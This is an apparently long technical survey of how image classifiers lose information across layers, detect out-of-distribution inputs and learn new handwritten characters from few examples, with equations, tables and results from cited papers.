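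A network that scores 60% at its best layer and 45% at its last has an $r$ of 75%. Averaged over the new collections, $r$ was below 80% for 39 of the 64 networks and at least 95% for four. The number of training categories had the largest influence on $r$. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average $r$ from 64% to 78%, and higher resolution also helped. Masarczyk and colleagues had linked the tunnel to excess capacity, but Harun and colleagues found that capacity played a minor part. Among widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, only ResNet-50 showed a tunnel.

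There is a more direct link to neural collapse in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), which compares two parts of the same network. The average error on eight other image collections was 41.9% with features from the main body and 66.4% with features from a later, more collapsed part. The later part made fewer errors on the original 100 categories, though. In a second network it also detected unfamiliar images better, with an error of 69.5% against 90.6%, so features that are worse for learning new categories can be better for noticing them. (Other work, such as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), found that some middle layers detect unfamiliar images better than the logits do.)

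Across different networks, the amount of collapse is a poor predictor of error on other datasets. Of the paper's two main networks, the more collapsed one had the lower error, 41.9% against 57.4%.

Middle layers can also help when the categories stay the same and only the appearance changes. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that these layers often gave better results than the last layer, even without labelled examples from the new source.

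### Unseen calligraphers

The closest of these experiments to handwriting used Chinese calligraphy. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) took six networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them to name the calligrapher who had drawn a character. They trained the networks on work by 15 of the 20 calligraphers in the collection and kept the other five for testing. All six networks recognised the 15 familiar calligraphers with 98% or 99% accuracy.

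The researchers then tested whether each layer's features separated the five unseen artists. They sorted the images into five groups by the similarity of their features, without using labels, and scored how well the groups matched the true artists, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Each network's best layer scored between 0.50 and 0.78. Next they trained linear probes on 500 labelled images by the unseen artists. These probes were 93% to 97% accurate, compared with about 20% for guessing.

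The same networks did worse on photographs. After further training them on 15 categories from CIFAR-100, the researchers tested them on five kinds of flower that they believed ImageNet lacked. Groups found without labels matched the kinds of flower poorly, scoring between 0.04 and 0.26, but linear probes still reached 67% to 90% accuracy. Even in the network that scored 0.04, where the flowers formed no recognisable groups, a probe trained on labelled examples identified two-thirds of them. Failing to find groups is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost a distinction.

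The best depth for separating the unseen categories varied by network. One network separated them best in its early layers and another only at the end, though each network's best layer was usually the same for calligraphy and photographs. Accuracy on familiar artists was also little help in choosing a network that would group unseen artists well. A companion study, *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification* (Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker, 2024), reports two networks with 99% accuracy whose grouping results for unseen artists were 0.63 and 0.79. As training continued, accuracy kept rising while the grouping results sometimes levelled off or fell.

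These figures are probably favourable. The networks had been trained on ImageNet before they saw any calligraphy, and the researchers needed the true labels to pick the best layer. The choice of task also helps, because telling 15 artists apart requires attention to fine details of brushwork, and the same details identify a sixteenth. Training a digit classifier instead encourages it to ignore differences between writers, since it must give the same answer whoever wrote the 7.

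### What the output step removes

One loss occurs in every classifier of this kind, however it trained. The digit reader described earlier has 150 features and ten logits, and softmax uses only the differences between the logits. All ten probabilities therefore depend on just nine numbers:

$$z_k - z_0 = (w_k - w_0)\cdot h + (b_k - b_0), \qquad k = 1,\dots,9.$$

These nine numbers depend on at most nine independent directions among the 150. Two letters whose features differ only in the other 141 directions get the same probabilities, even if the features separate them perfectly.

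There is good evidence that digit features keep such differences. Jiang's MNIST network read the digits of most other scripts well after he refitted only its output layer. It could hardly have done so if its features had kept only each character's resemblance to a Western digit. However, he refitted the layer with thousands of labelled digits, and differences that can be learned from that many examples may be too small to learn from five.

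The output step is therefore the only place where a digit reader certainly loses information about unfamiliar letters. The layers just before it tend to lose more when a deep network trains for a long time on a few categories of small, unvaried images, and less when it has many categories or must also tell individual images apart. They first lose information about anything that varies within a known category or never varies in the training data, such as the width of the bars. Most of the evidence on layers comes from deep networks and photographs, and a digit reader with only three layers before its output has little room for a tunnel. Fitting probes at several layers of a particular network would show whether a given script needs only a new output step or retraining of the earlier layers too.

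## Detecting inputs that belong to no known category

A digit classifier can refuse to label a θ only if something it computes differs between θ and the digits. The usual method computes a score from the logits or features that is higher for more familiar inputs, and rejects any input that scores below a cut-off. Designers rarely have a sample of the unknown inputs, so they normally use known ones to set the cut-off, for instance so that the classifier accepts 95% of them.

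### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is just the classifier's confidence:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

The highest softmax probability measures how sure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two earlier inputs, with logits of 5, 1 and 0 and of −15, −19 and −20, both score 97.6%.

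The maximum logit keeps the level, so it gives these inputs scores of 5 and −15. The energy score also keeps the level but combines all the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy score measures how much support an input gets from all the known categories together, regardless of which category ranks highest. The two inputs score 5.02 and −14.98. Energy is the negative of this score, so familiar inputs have low energy.

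Rules based on softmax and energy can treat ambiguous inputs differently. Suppose a scrawl could be a 4 or a 9, and both digits have a logit of 6 while the other eight have logits of 0. The confidence is 49.5%, so a rule based on softmax would probably reject the scrawl. Its energy score is 6.7, slightly higher than the 6.0 of a clear digit with a single logit of 6, so a rule based on energy would accept it. The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the confidence. With ten categories, the confidence is at least 10%, so the energy score is at most 2.3 above the maximum logit, and the energy score and maximum logit often rank inputs similarly.

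Both scores rely on unfamiliar inputs having lower logits, which training doesn't guarantee. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, cite earlier observations that the features of unknown images tend to be smaller overall, which would make the logits smaller too. In their tests, replacing softmax with the maximum logit raised the AUROC by 0.3 to 3.5 points on each of six standard benchmarks.

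### Distance between features

The Mahalanobis score skips the logits and uses the features $h$. It requires the average features $\mu_c$ of each known category $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in directions where known inputs vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the nearest average in the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. An input 2 units away in the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. The score therefore measures whether the features are unusually far from those of every known category. The classifier can still give a confident label to an input that is far away in this sense.

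### Training with sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The designer collects images that belong to no known category and adds a second part to the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Bigr].$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on known inputs $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. For an outlier $x'$, the second part is lowest when all $K$ labels have equal probability. If a digit reader gives a letter a 91% chance of being a 4 and 1% for each other digit, the second part is 4.15. If it gives every digit 10%, the second part is 2.30, the minimum. After this training, low confidence can mean either doubt between labels or a resemblance to the sample outliers.

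The method's weakness is the choice of outliers. Hein and colleagues trained a digit network to give low confidence on noise, but its confidence on letters stayed at 75%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, using outliers from another photograph collection. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new category, but not MNIST digits. It also misclassified more images from its ten known categories, and its accuracy fell by over 10% when these categories changed in appearance.

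Another option is to add a label for "anything else" and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues did this with a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra examples. The network put bottles and cans under the extra label, since they are similar to cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known categories.

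### Unknowns that resemble known categories

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to measure how much an unknown category's resemblance to known ones affects detection. For birds, they used a dataset that describes each species by 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and sorted the unknown species by how many of these they shared with a known one. For ImageNet, they used the distance between categories in a tree of concepts. The table gives the AUROC they obtained with the maximum logit.

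| Known categories | Unknowns less like the known categories | Unknowns more like them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 species of bird | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| 50 aircraft models | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 78.7% | 72.8% |

The number of unknown categories mattered much less. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 in the ImageNet test lowered the AUROC by about 0.6 points.

Researchers still use this benchmark, and similar unknowns are still hard to detect. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) used it to compare detection methods on features from DINOv2, a large network pre-trained without labels. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the known birds, the softmax score also accepted 82.4% of the unknown ones. ViM, which combines features and logits, accepted 61.5%, and their proposed method accepted 49.1%.

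Human judgments of similarity are only a rough guide to how hard a new category is to detect, though. Vaze and colleagues trained networks on six of the ten MNIST digits and tested them on all ten. The maximum logit detected the other four digits with an AUROC of 99.3%, and the ordinary softmax score had already reached 97.8% in earlier work. Hendrycks and Gimpel's simpler network detected printed letters with an AUROC of only 85%, although one might expect letters to be easier to detect than unseen digits.

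### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained only on known categories need not learn what separates them from everything else. An unknown input may therefore have the same features as a known one, in which case no score can distinguish them.

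A small image network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 labelled these three categories with 95% accuracy. When the network was tested on dogs, a plot of its features showed the dogs almost entirely overlapping the cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Dogs share the fur and ears that are enough to distinguish a cat from a truck.

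To measure this kind of overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues took the features of networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, to labelled examples of both known and unknown images. They then tested it on further images of both kinds. A real detector has no labelled unknowns, so Li and colleagues treat any separation the Oracle fails to achieve as an error that no detector using these features could avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult collection of new categories, this error was still over 5 points of AUROC for the largest network they tested, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data.

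Even when an unfamiliar input differs from the known categories in some features, irrelevant variation in the others can hide the difference, because the detector has no advance information about which features matter. Suppose a digit reader has 150 independent, normally distributed features, and a letter differs from the nearest digit by four standard deviations in one of them. A score based on this feature alone would detect the letter with an AUROC of 99.5%. The Mahalanobis score adds up squared deviations over all 150 features, and for ordinary digits this sum has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of about 17. The letter adds only 16 to the sum on average, so the AUROC drops to about 73%.

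Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but they needed the unknown images to find those directions. The directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and wildlife.

Scores based on logits also do not reliably distinguish uncertainty about which label applies from uncertainty about whether any label applies. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network has low confidence in any single label. The scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar objects, and the scores detected the stripes no better than chance.

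Li and colleagues argue that the popular remedies don't remove the mismatch. One remedy is to train several networks, or a distribution over networks, and reject inputs on which they disagree. This disagreement reflects a lack of training data, so it shrinks as the training set grows, but adding photographs of a known category, such as airplanes, doesn't make unknown categories any rarer. In a test with three known categories, detection got worse as the researchers added training data.

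Another remedy is to model how likely each input is under the known source and reject the unlikely ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unknown inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The true model of the known inputs rejects values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model that places the known inputs far below 0 ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, and its AUROC is 92.1%. A more accurate model of the known inputs can therefore be worse at detecting unknown ones, because the best rule also depends on where the unknown inputs lie.

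The argument establishes that these methods have no general guarantee, but the evidence that errors are unavoidable is weaker than it may seem. The Oracle is a linear classifier, so a curved boundary might separate some of the images it confuses. The result for dogs comes from one score on a network with only three categories. That network's features may still contain a usable difference between cats and dogs, as the features in Dyballa and colleagues' test did for unseen flowers. A score that measures the wrong thing can also be useful if it usually agrees with the right thing. Confidence was never designed to detect foreign characters, but it detected them with an AUROC of 96% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many categories generally helps, and that a label for "anything else" can work if its examples are representative of the unknowns that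 will arrive.

### Better classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues had already reported the best evidence for this more hopeful view. Across the standard benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between networks' accuracy on known categories and their AUROC for detecting unknown ones. That figure probably overstates the link, because it combines easy and hard image collections, and a collection of small, varied photographs makes both tasks harder. The ImageNet comparison avoids this problem because every network was tested on the same images. The correlation there was 0.88 for unknown categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

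They also tested the link by improving a plain classifier. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and similar changes raised the AUROC of the softmax score on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 57.7% in earlier work to 82.7%. Using the maximum logit instead gave 83.0%. The best specialised method they tested scored 82.5% after the same improvements, so much of its earlier advantage seems to have come from better training in general.

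Their results are more convincing than their explanation, which suggests that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated and that a well-calibrated classifier should have low confidence on new categories. A digit reader can be almost perfectly calibrated on digits and still give letters 82% confidence. Richer features may be a better explanation, because a network that separates 120 breeds of dog has to represent more of an image than one that separates cats from trucks, and this also gives it more ways to detect a new animal.

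On this reading, the two papers are compatible. Li and colleagues describe errors that remain no matter how good the score is, while Vaze and colleagues show that better classifiers make fewer errors overall. The improved classifier's AUROC was still only 72.8% on the harder ImageNet unknowns.

### Stronger features and confident mistakes

A method can improve the average result and still do worse on the most harmful cases. Many systems send only low-confidence inputs to a person, so unknown inputs with high confidence are the most likely to go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues measured how often the rejection rule accepted unknown inputs to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence. On the bird test, the softmax rule accepted 44.2% of these inputs, compared with 16.3% of all unknown inputs.

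They then compared two feature networks on aircraft, using the softmax score and the energy score. Accuracy here is the share of known aircraft that the system both accepted and labelled correctly.

| Features | Score | Accuracy on known aircraft | High-confidence unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | softmax | 10.1% | 48.4% |
| DINOv2 | softmax | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-50 | energy | 20.4% | 92.8% |
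| DINOv2 | energy | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The stronger features raised both accuracy and the rate of confident false acceptance. But the rate covers only unknowns that reach 90% confidence, and which unknowns do so depends on the feature network. Suppose 400 unknown aircraft reached 90% confidence with ResNet-50 and only 200 did with DINOv2. The rule would then accept 194 of them with ResNet-50 and 174 with DINOv2, so there would be fewer confident mistakes even though the rate rose. The ResNet-50 system was also a poor baseline, since it correctly accepted only one known aircraft in ten with softmax. The safest conclusion is that better features don't make high confidence trustworthy.

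Chen and colleagues propose a defence that checks whether an input fits the category the classifier has chosen. It tests whether the input is close to training examples of that category, whether it is clearly farther from those of any other, whether most of its nearest neighbours have the same label, and whether the category's average is the closest by a clear margin. The method uses the weakest of these four results, so a good result on one check can't make up for failing another. It combines that result with a measure of how far the input's features fall outside the directions in which known inputs vary.

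The defence cut the rate of confident false acceptance to 19.8% for birds and 7.1% for aircraft, but it also rejected 41% of the known birds and 70% of the known aircraft. It still did better than the competing scores at equal rates of wrong rejection. For aircraft, the last measure alone cut false acceptance to 7.0%, so the four checks on the chosen category added nothing.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, describe a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights several times and compares the average answer with the original one. They expect the noise to shift the answers for known inputs in a consistent direction, while for unknown inputs the changes cancel out. The defence therefore treats inputs whose average answer hardly changes as unknown. It then uses these inputs as training examples for two further classifiers, which look for unknowns among the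 rest.

Zhao and colleagues report better results than competing methods on most measures, but their design avoids the difficulty that Li and colleagues describe. They tuned the settings on a validation set that included a fifth of the examples from the unknown categories, and tested on the rest. A designer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive has no such examples to tune on.

### Unseen devices on a network

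The same difficulty arises without neural networks. In *From Flows to Functions*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2025) identified cameras, hubs and other household devices by the internet services they use. For each of 13 known device types, they recorded a fingerprint of how regularly it used each service. They then found the most similar fingerprint for each eight-day period of new traffic. If the similarity was more than three standard deviations below the usual level for known devices, the system answered "unknown".

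When tested on only the 13 known types, the system correctly identified an average of 97% of each type's traffic. The researchers then added 22 types it had not been trained on. Rejection rates for these varied widely, which an average would not show. The system rejected ten of the new types more than 99% of the time and another three more than half the time, but it could not reliably reject the other nine.

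About 80% of the unknown traffic that the system accepted was assigned to two of the known types, and 49% was assigned to a single model of camera. Nearly all the traffic labelled as that camera was labelled correctly in the test without unknown devices, but very little was when they were included.

Overlapping features may well be the cause. Two of the known devices used only the standard service for encrypted web traffic, so their fingerprints were identical and the researchers had to separate them by traffic volume. An unseen device that used only this service would have the same fingerprint, so no similarity cut-off could reject it without also rejecting the two known devices.

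### When detection can be learned

These experiments all use particular sets of unknown inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues looked for conditions that would guarantee a method works, given enough data. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), adds matching results for AUROC.

In their setting, a method receives $n$ labelled examples from the known categories and nothing else. It returns a rule $h$, which either labels an input or rejects it. If a share $\alpha$ of later inputs is unknown, the rule's error is

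$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on known inputs, including wrong rejections, and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the share of unknown inputs that the rule accepts. Detection is learnable if a single method gets ever closer to the lowest possible error as $n$ grows, for every pair of known and unknown sources under consideration.

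Fang and colleagues show that this requires, for every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

The right-hand side allows a different rule for each term. A rule that rejects everything brings $R^{\text{out}}$ to zero, and a perfect classifier that never rejects brings $R^{\text{in}}$ to zero. The left-hand side requires a single rule that does both. The condition is necessary because the training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the method must return a rule that is nearly the best whether unknowns are rare or common.

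The condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose a tenth of the known inputs are zeros, a tenth of the unknown inputs are the letter O, and the two look identical. Any rule must treat the zeros and the Os alike, so if half of all inputs are unknown, even the best rule has an error of 5%, while the right-hand side of the condition is zero. The best rule accepts the shape if digits are more common than letters and rejects it if letters are more common. Training examples that are all digits can't show which is more common, however many there are.

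Detection can be impossible to learn even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The theorem also requires that some rule in the family can reject any given input and that there is no limit on how many inputs the rules can accept. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough here because unknown inputs may lie anywhere that the known ones don't, including the gaps between training examples.

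A proof for fully connected networks shows that detecting unknown inputs, when they don't overlap with known ones, is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{784}$ possible MNIST-sized images, or about $10^{1888}$. Without further assumptions, any image absent from the training set could be an unknown one, so the guarantee may require seeing nearly every possible digit, which makes it useless in practice.

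Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable under other assumptions, where the number of known sources is limited and, for each one, a single rule performs nearly as well as possible both on inputs from that source and on inputs from every unknown source that might accompany it. They expect this condition to hold in practice when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style. They conclude that no single detection method will work everywhere.

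Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by showing that the absence of overlap isn't always enough, even with no limit fixed in advance on the number of training examples. A minimum distance is enough, however. If every unknown input is more than $\tau$ from every known one, a method can accept exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows.

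The method can still need a very large number of examples. If the known inputs fill a ball in ten dimensions with a diameter of $10\tau$, covering it takes at least $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, examples. The method also needs a distance that separates the categories. A handwritten O can be as close to a zero as another zero is, and a network may map inputs that are far apart as images to nearby features.

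These theorems, like Ben-David and colleagues' bound for changes in appearance, cover the worst case among many possible sources, so they don't imply that a digit reader must fail on Greek letters. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack.

### When unknown inputs are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unknown inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown. The detector considered earlier, which rejects 80% of unknown inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of known ones, would on average reject 80 unknown inputs and 495 known ones.

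| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Known inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged inputs, or 13.9%, are really unknown. In the notation used earlier, with $u$ = 1%, $r$ = 80% and $f$ = 5%, that share is

$$\frac{u\,r}{u\,r + (1-u)\,f}.$$

If 10% of inputs were unknown, about 64% of the inputs flagged by the same detector would be unknown. If only 1% were unknown, the detector would have to reduce the share of known inputs it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.8% for half of its flags to be correct.

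Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged forms. If a clerk checks them all, finding each unknown input takes about seven checks, which may be worth the effort to keep a false digit out of a bank record. If the system discards them automatically, it loses 495 valid forms to stop 80 unknown inputs. In either case, the system accepts 20 unknown inputs as ordinary digits.

A rejection rate of 80% is also optimistic for unknowns that resemble known categories. In Chen and colleagues' bird test, with 5% of known birds wrongly rejected, the softmax score would flag 513 images, including about 18 of the 100 unknown birds. Their own method would flag 546 images, including about 51 of the unknown birds.

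The number of flagged inputs is a poor sign that unknown categories have started to arrive. The detector in the table would flag about 500 of 10,000 inputs if none were unknown, and 575 if 1% were. If slightly darker scans raised the rate of wrong rejections from 5% to 5.75%, the number would rise by the same amount, so someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out which has happened.

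## Learning a new alphabet from a few examples

Once a clerk has found Greek letters on many of the flagged forms, the next step is to teach the system those letters. A network that starts from scratch needs many labelled examples. *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (Hlynsson, Escalante-B. and Wiskott, 2019) reports that a small convolutional network read 72% of MNIST test digits correctly after training on five examples of each digit, 91% after 50 and 98.9% after 6,000. A person who has seen a single θ can usually pick out the next one. Few-shot methods try to close this gap by training on other alphabets first, so that the system already has a good estimate of how characters vary before it sees a new one.

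### Omniglot and the matching task

The standard test for learning new characters from a few examples is Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. It has only 20 examples of each character, compared with thousands of each digit in MNIST. Online workers copied the characters from printed versions with a mouse or trackpad while software recorded their strokes (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015, *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*). The alphabets have 14 to 55 characters each and include Greek, Hebrew and Korean, as well as scripts invented for a television series or a video game.

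Thirty of the alphabets, with 964 characters in total, form the background set available for training. The other 20 are for testing, so a system sees none of their characters beforehand. In the one-shot task, it receives one image of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 images, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The 20 images show different characters from the same alphabet, all drawn by someone other than the person who drew the first image.

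Forty people each did one trial from each of ten alphabets and chose the wrong image 4.5% of the time. They could probably do better, because they answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy. Lake and colleagues' method, Bayesian Program Learning, had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.5% for a plain convolutional network. The network had been trained to classify the 964 background characters, and the researchers then used its features to find the most similar image.

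These percentages come from only 400 trials each, so people made 18 errors, Bayesian Program Learning made 13 and the plain network made 54. The interval formula for test scores gives an error rate of about 2.5% to 6.5% for people and about 1.5% to 5.0% for Bayesian Program Learning. The test therefore can't show whether people or Bayesian Program Learning is better, but the plain network was clearly worse than both.

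### Building characters from strokes

Bayesian Program Learning represents a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. To find out what strokes usually look like, Lake and colleagues cut the pen movements from the background alphabets at every pause. They sorted the resulting 55,000 or so short movements into 1,250 basic types. A stroke is a chain of these movements. Each new stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or at an independent position.

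Let $\psi$ be the instructions for a character, $r$ one particular drawing of it and $I$ the resulting image. The model splits their joint probability into three factors:

$$P(\psi, r, I) = P(\psi)\,P(r\mid\psi)\,P(I\mid r).$$

$P(\psi)$ is high for instructions that resemble those of known characters. $P(r\mid\psi)$ describes how much hand movements vary from one drawing to the next, and $P(I\mid r)$ describes how the ink lands on the pixels.

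To recognise a character, the program thins the ink in the image to a skeleton, traces many pen movements that could have drawn it and keeps the most probable ones. It then adjusts these movements to fit a second image and calculates how probable that image is, given the first. In one of the paper's examples, the logarithm of this probability was −646 for another drawing of the same character, and −1,276 and −1,794 for two different characters. The program compares the new image with all 20 candidates, calculating the probability of each image given the other, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

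Lake and colleagues also disabled parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The error rate rose from 3.3% to 14.0% when they allowed only one continuous stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they let drawings of the same character vary three times as much as normal. Removing what the model had learned about which strokes are common and how they connect raised it only to 3.5%. Recognition seems to depend on building characters from strokes and having a realistic estimate of how drawings vary, while knowing the typical strokes of other alphabets adds little.

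### Comparing features with prototypes

Prototypical networks, the nearest-average method that Doersch and colleagues tested, contain nothing about pens or strokes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use a convolutional network $f$ to turn each image into a list of features, 64 of them for Omniglot. The prototype $c_k$ of a category is the average of the features of its labelled examples $S_k$:

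$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f(x_i).$$

With only one example, the prototype is simply that example's features. The probability of each label then depends on the squared distance from the new image to each prototype:

$$p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2}}.$$

The network trains on a long series of small tests, called episodes. In the Omniglot experiments, each episode used 60 randomly chosen background characters and computed a prototype for each from one or five examples. Training then adjusted the network so that other images of these characters landed closer to the right prototype. Because the characters change between episodes, the network has to learn features that separate characters in general and can't rely on a fixed list of labels.

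Adding a letter requires no retraining. If we write $h$ for $f(x)$ and expand the squared distance, the term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every category and cancels in the softmax. What remains for category $k$ is

$$2c_k\cdot h - \lVert c_k\rVert^2.$$

The score $2c_k\cdot h - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$ has the same form as the digit reader's final step, $w_k\cdot h + b_k$, with $w_k = 2c_k$ and $b_k = -\lVert c_k\rVert^2$. One example of θ is therefore enough to set the weights for a new label, but the label will be useful only if the features separate θ from the other categories.

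The softmax also brings back the problem of confident answers to strange inputs. Suppose there are two features, and the prototypes lie at (0,0) and (4,0). The point (1,1) has squared distances of 2 and 10, so it goes to the first category with a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} \approx 99.97\%.$$

The point (0,50) is far from both prototypes, with squared distances of 2,500 and 2,516. The difference is now 16, so the network assigns it to the first category with even higher confidence, above 99.9999%. In general, for a point $(a,b)$, the first category leads by

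$$(a-4)^2 - a^2 = 16 - 8a,$$

and $b$ has no effect at all. A point 50 units away gets exactly the same confidence as a point on the prototype itself.

Few-shot learning therefore doesn't teach a classifier to reject inputs that fit none of its categories. A designer can add a rule that refuses any input too far from the nearest prototype, which would easily catch the point at (0,50). But the training loss depends only on differences between distances, so it doesn't force unknown characters to land far from every prototype. A cut-off is also hard to choose for a category with one example, because a single drawing doesn't show how much other people's versions differ. The designer would have to estimate that variation from the background characters.

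### How later tests became easier

Snell and colleagues reported 96.0% accuracy with one example of each of 20 characters. Their test drew the characters from different alphabets, unlike the test given to people, so their 4.0% error rate is not directly comparable with the slightly higher human rate.

Letters from the same alphabet often differ only in a small detail, as O and Q do, and in the original task one person drew all 20 letters. If the choices instead include a Braille pattern, a Korean letter and a Sanskrit one, a rough impression of the shape is often enough to exclude most of them. The new version also made training easier. It used more background characters and counted each one's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters, which raised the number of training categories from 964 to 4,800.

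Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed the first three years of work on the dataset in *The Omniglot challenge* and retrained prototypical networks for the original task. The table gives the error rates they collected. In the first three columns of figures, all 20 choices come from one alphabet.

| Method | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets | 30 background alphabets with rotated copies | Mixed alphabets, 40 background alphabets with rotated copies |
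|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | not applicable | not applicable | not reported |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Plain convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

On the original task, the prototypical network did no better than the plain network from 2015. Its error rate fell from 13.7% to 6.0% when the researchers added rotated characters to the training data, and to 4.0% when they also mixed the alphabets and trained on ten more. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training categories.

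Testing a method that doesn't train on other alphabets isolates the effect of mixing alphabets in the test. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) describes such a method, which fits ten overlapping clouds of points to the ink of each character. It compares two characters by counting the pixels where their clouds overlap and subtracting a penalty for those where they don't. The method got 71.0% right when the 20 characters came from one alphabet and 84.2% when they came from anywhere in the collection. Mixing the alphabets therefore removed nearly half of its errors.

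The networks' results are worst with five background alphabets. Lake and colleagues argue that this setting is closer to human experience, because most people know only one or a few alphabets. They used two sets of five, both including Latin and Greek. The prototypical network had error rates of 30.8% and 29.3%, compared with 4.3% and 4.0% for Bayesian Program Learning.

### The original task since 2019

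Neural networks have since caught up on the original task. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) trained a network to decide whether two images show the same character. It divides each image into a grid of 256 regions and relates these regions to one another, first within each image and then between the two. This lets it compare a stroke in one drawing with the corresponding stroke in the other, even if they are in different places.

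With 30 background alphabets and no rotated copies, the network made 10 errors in 400 trials (2.5%). People made 18, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but it uses the fact that the 20 test images in each group of trials all show different characters, which lets the program assign them by elimination. The people in the experiment couldn't do this because they saw only one trial from each alphabet. Neither could someone reading a real page, where letters repeat. The 2.5% is therefore the fair figure to compare with the human one.

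With five background alphabets, the network's error rate was 21%. Adding rotated copies of the background characters reduced it to 4.9%, close to Bayesian Program Learning's 4.2%.

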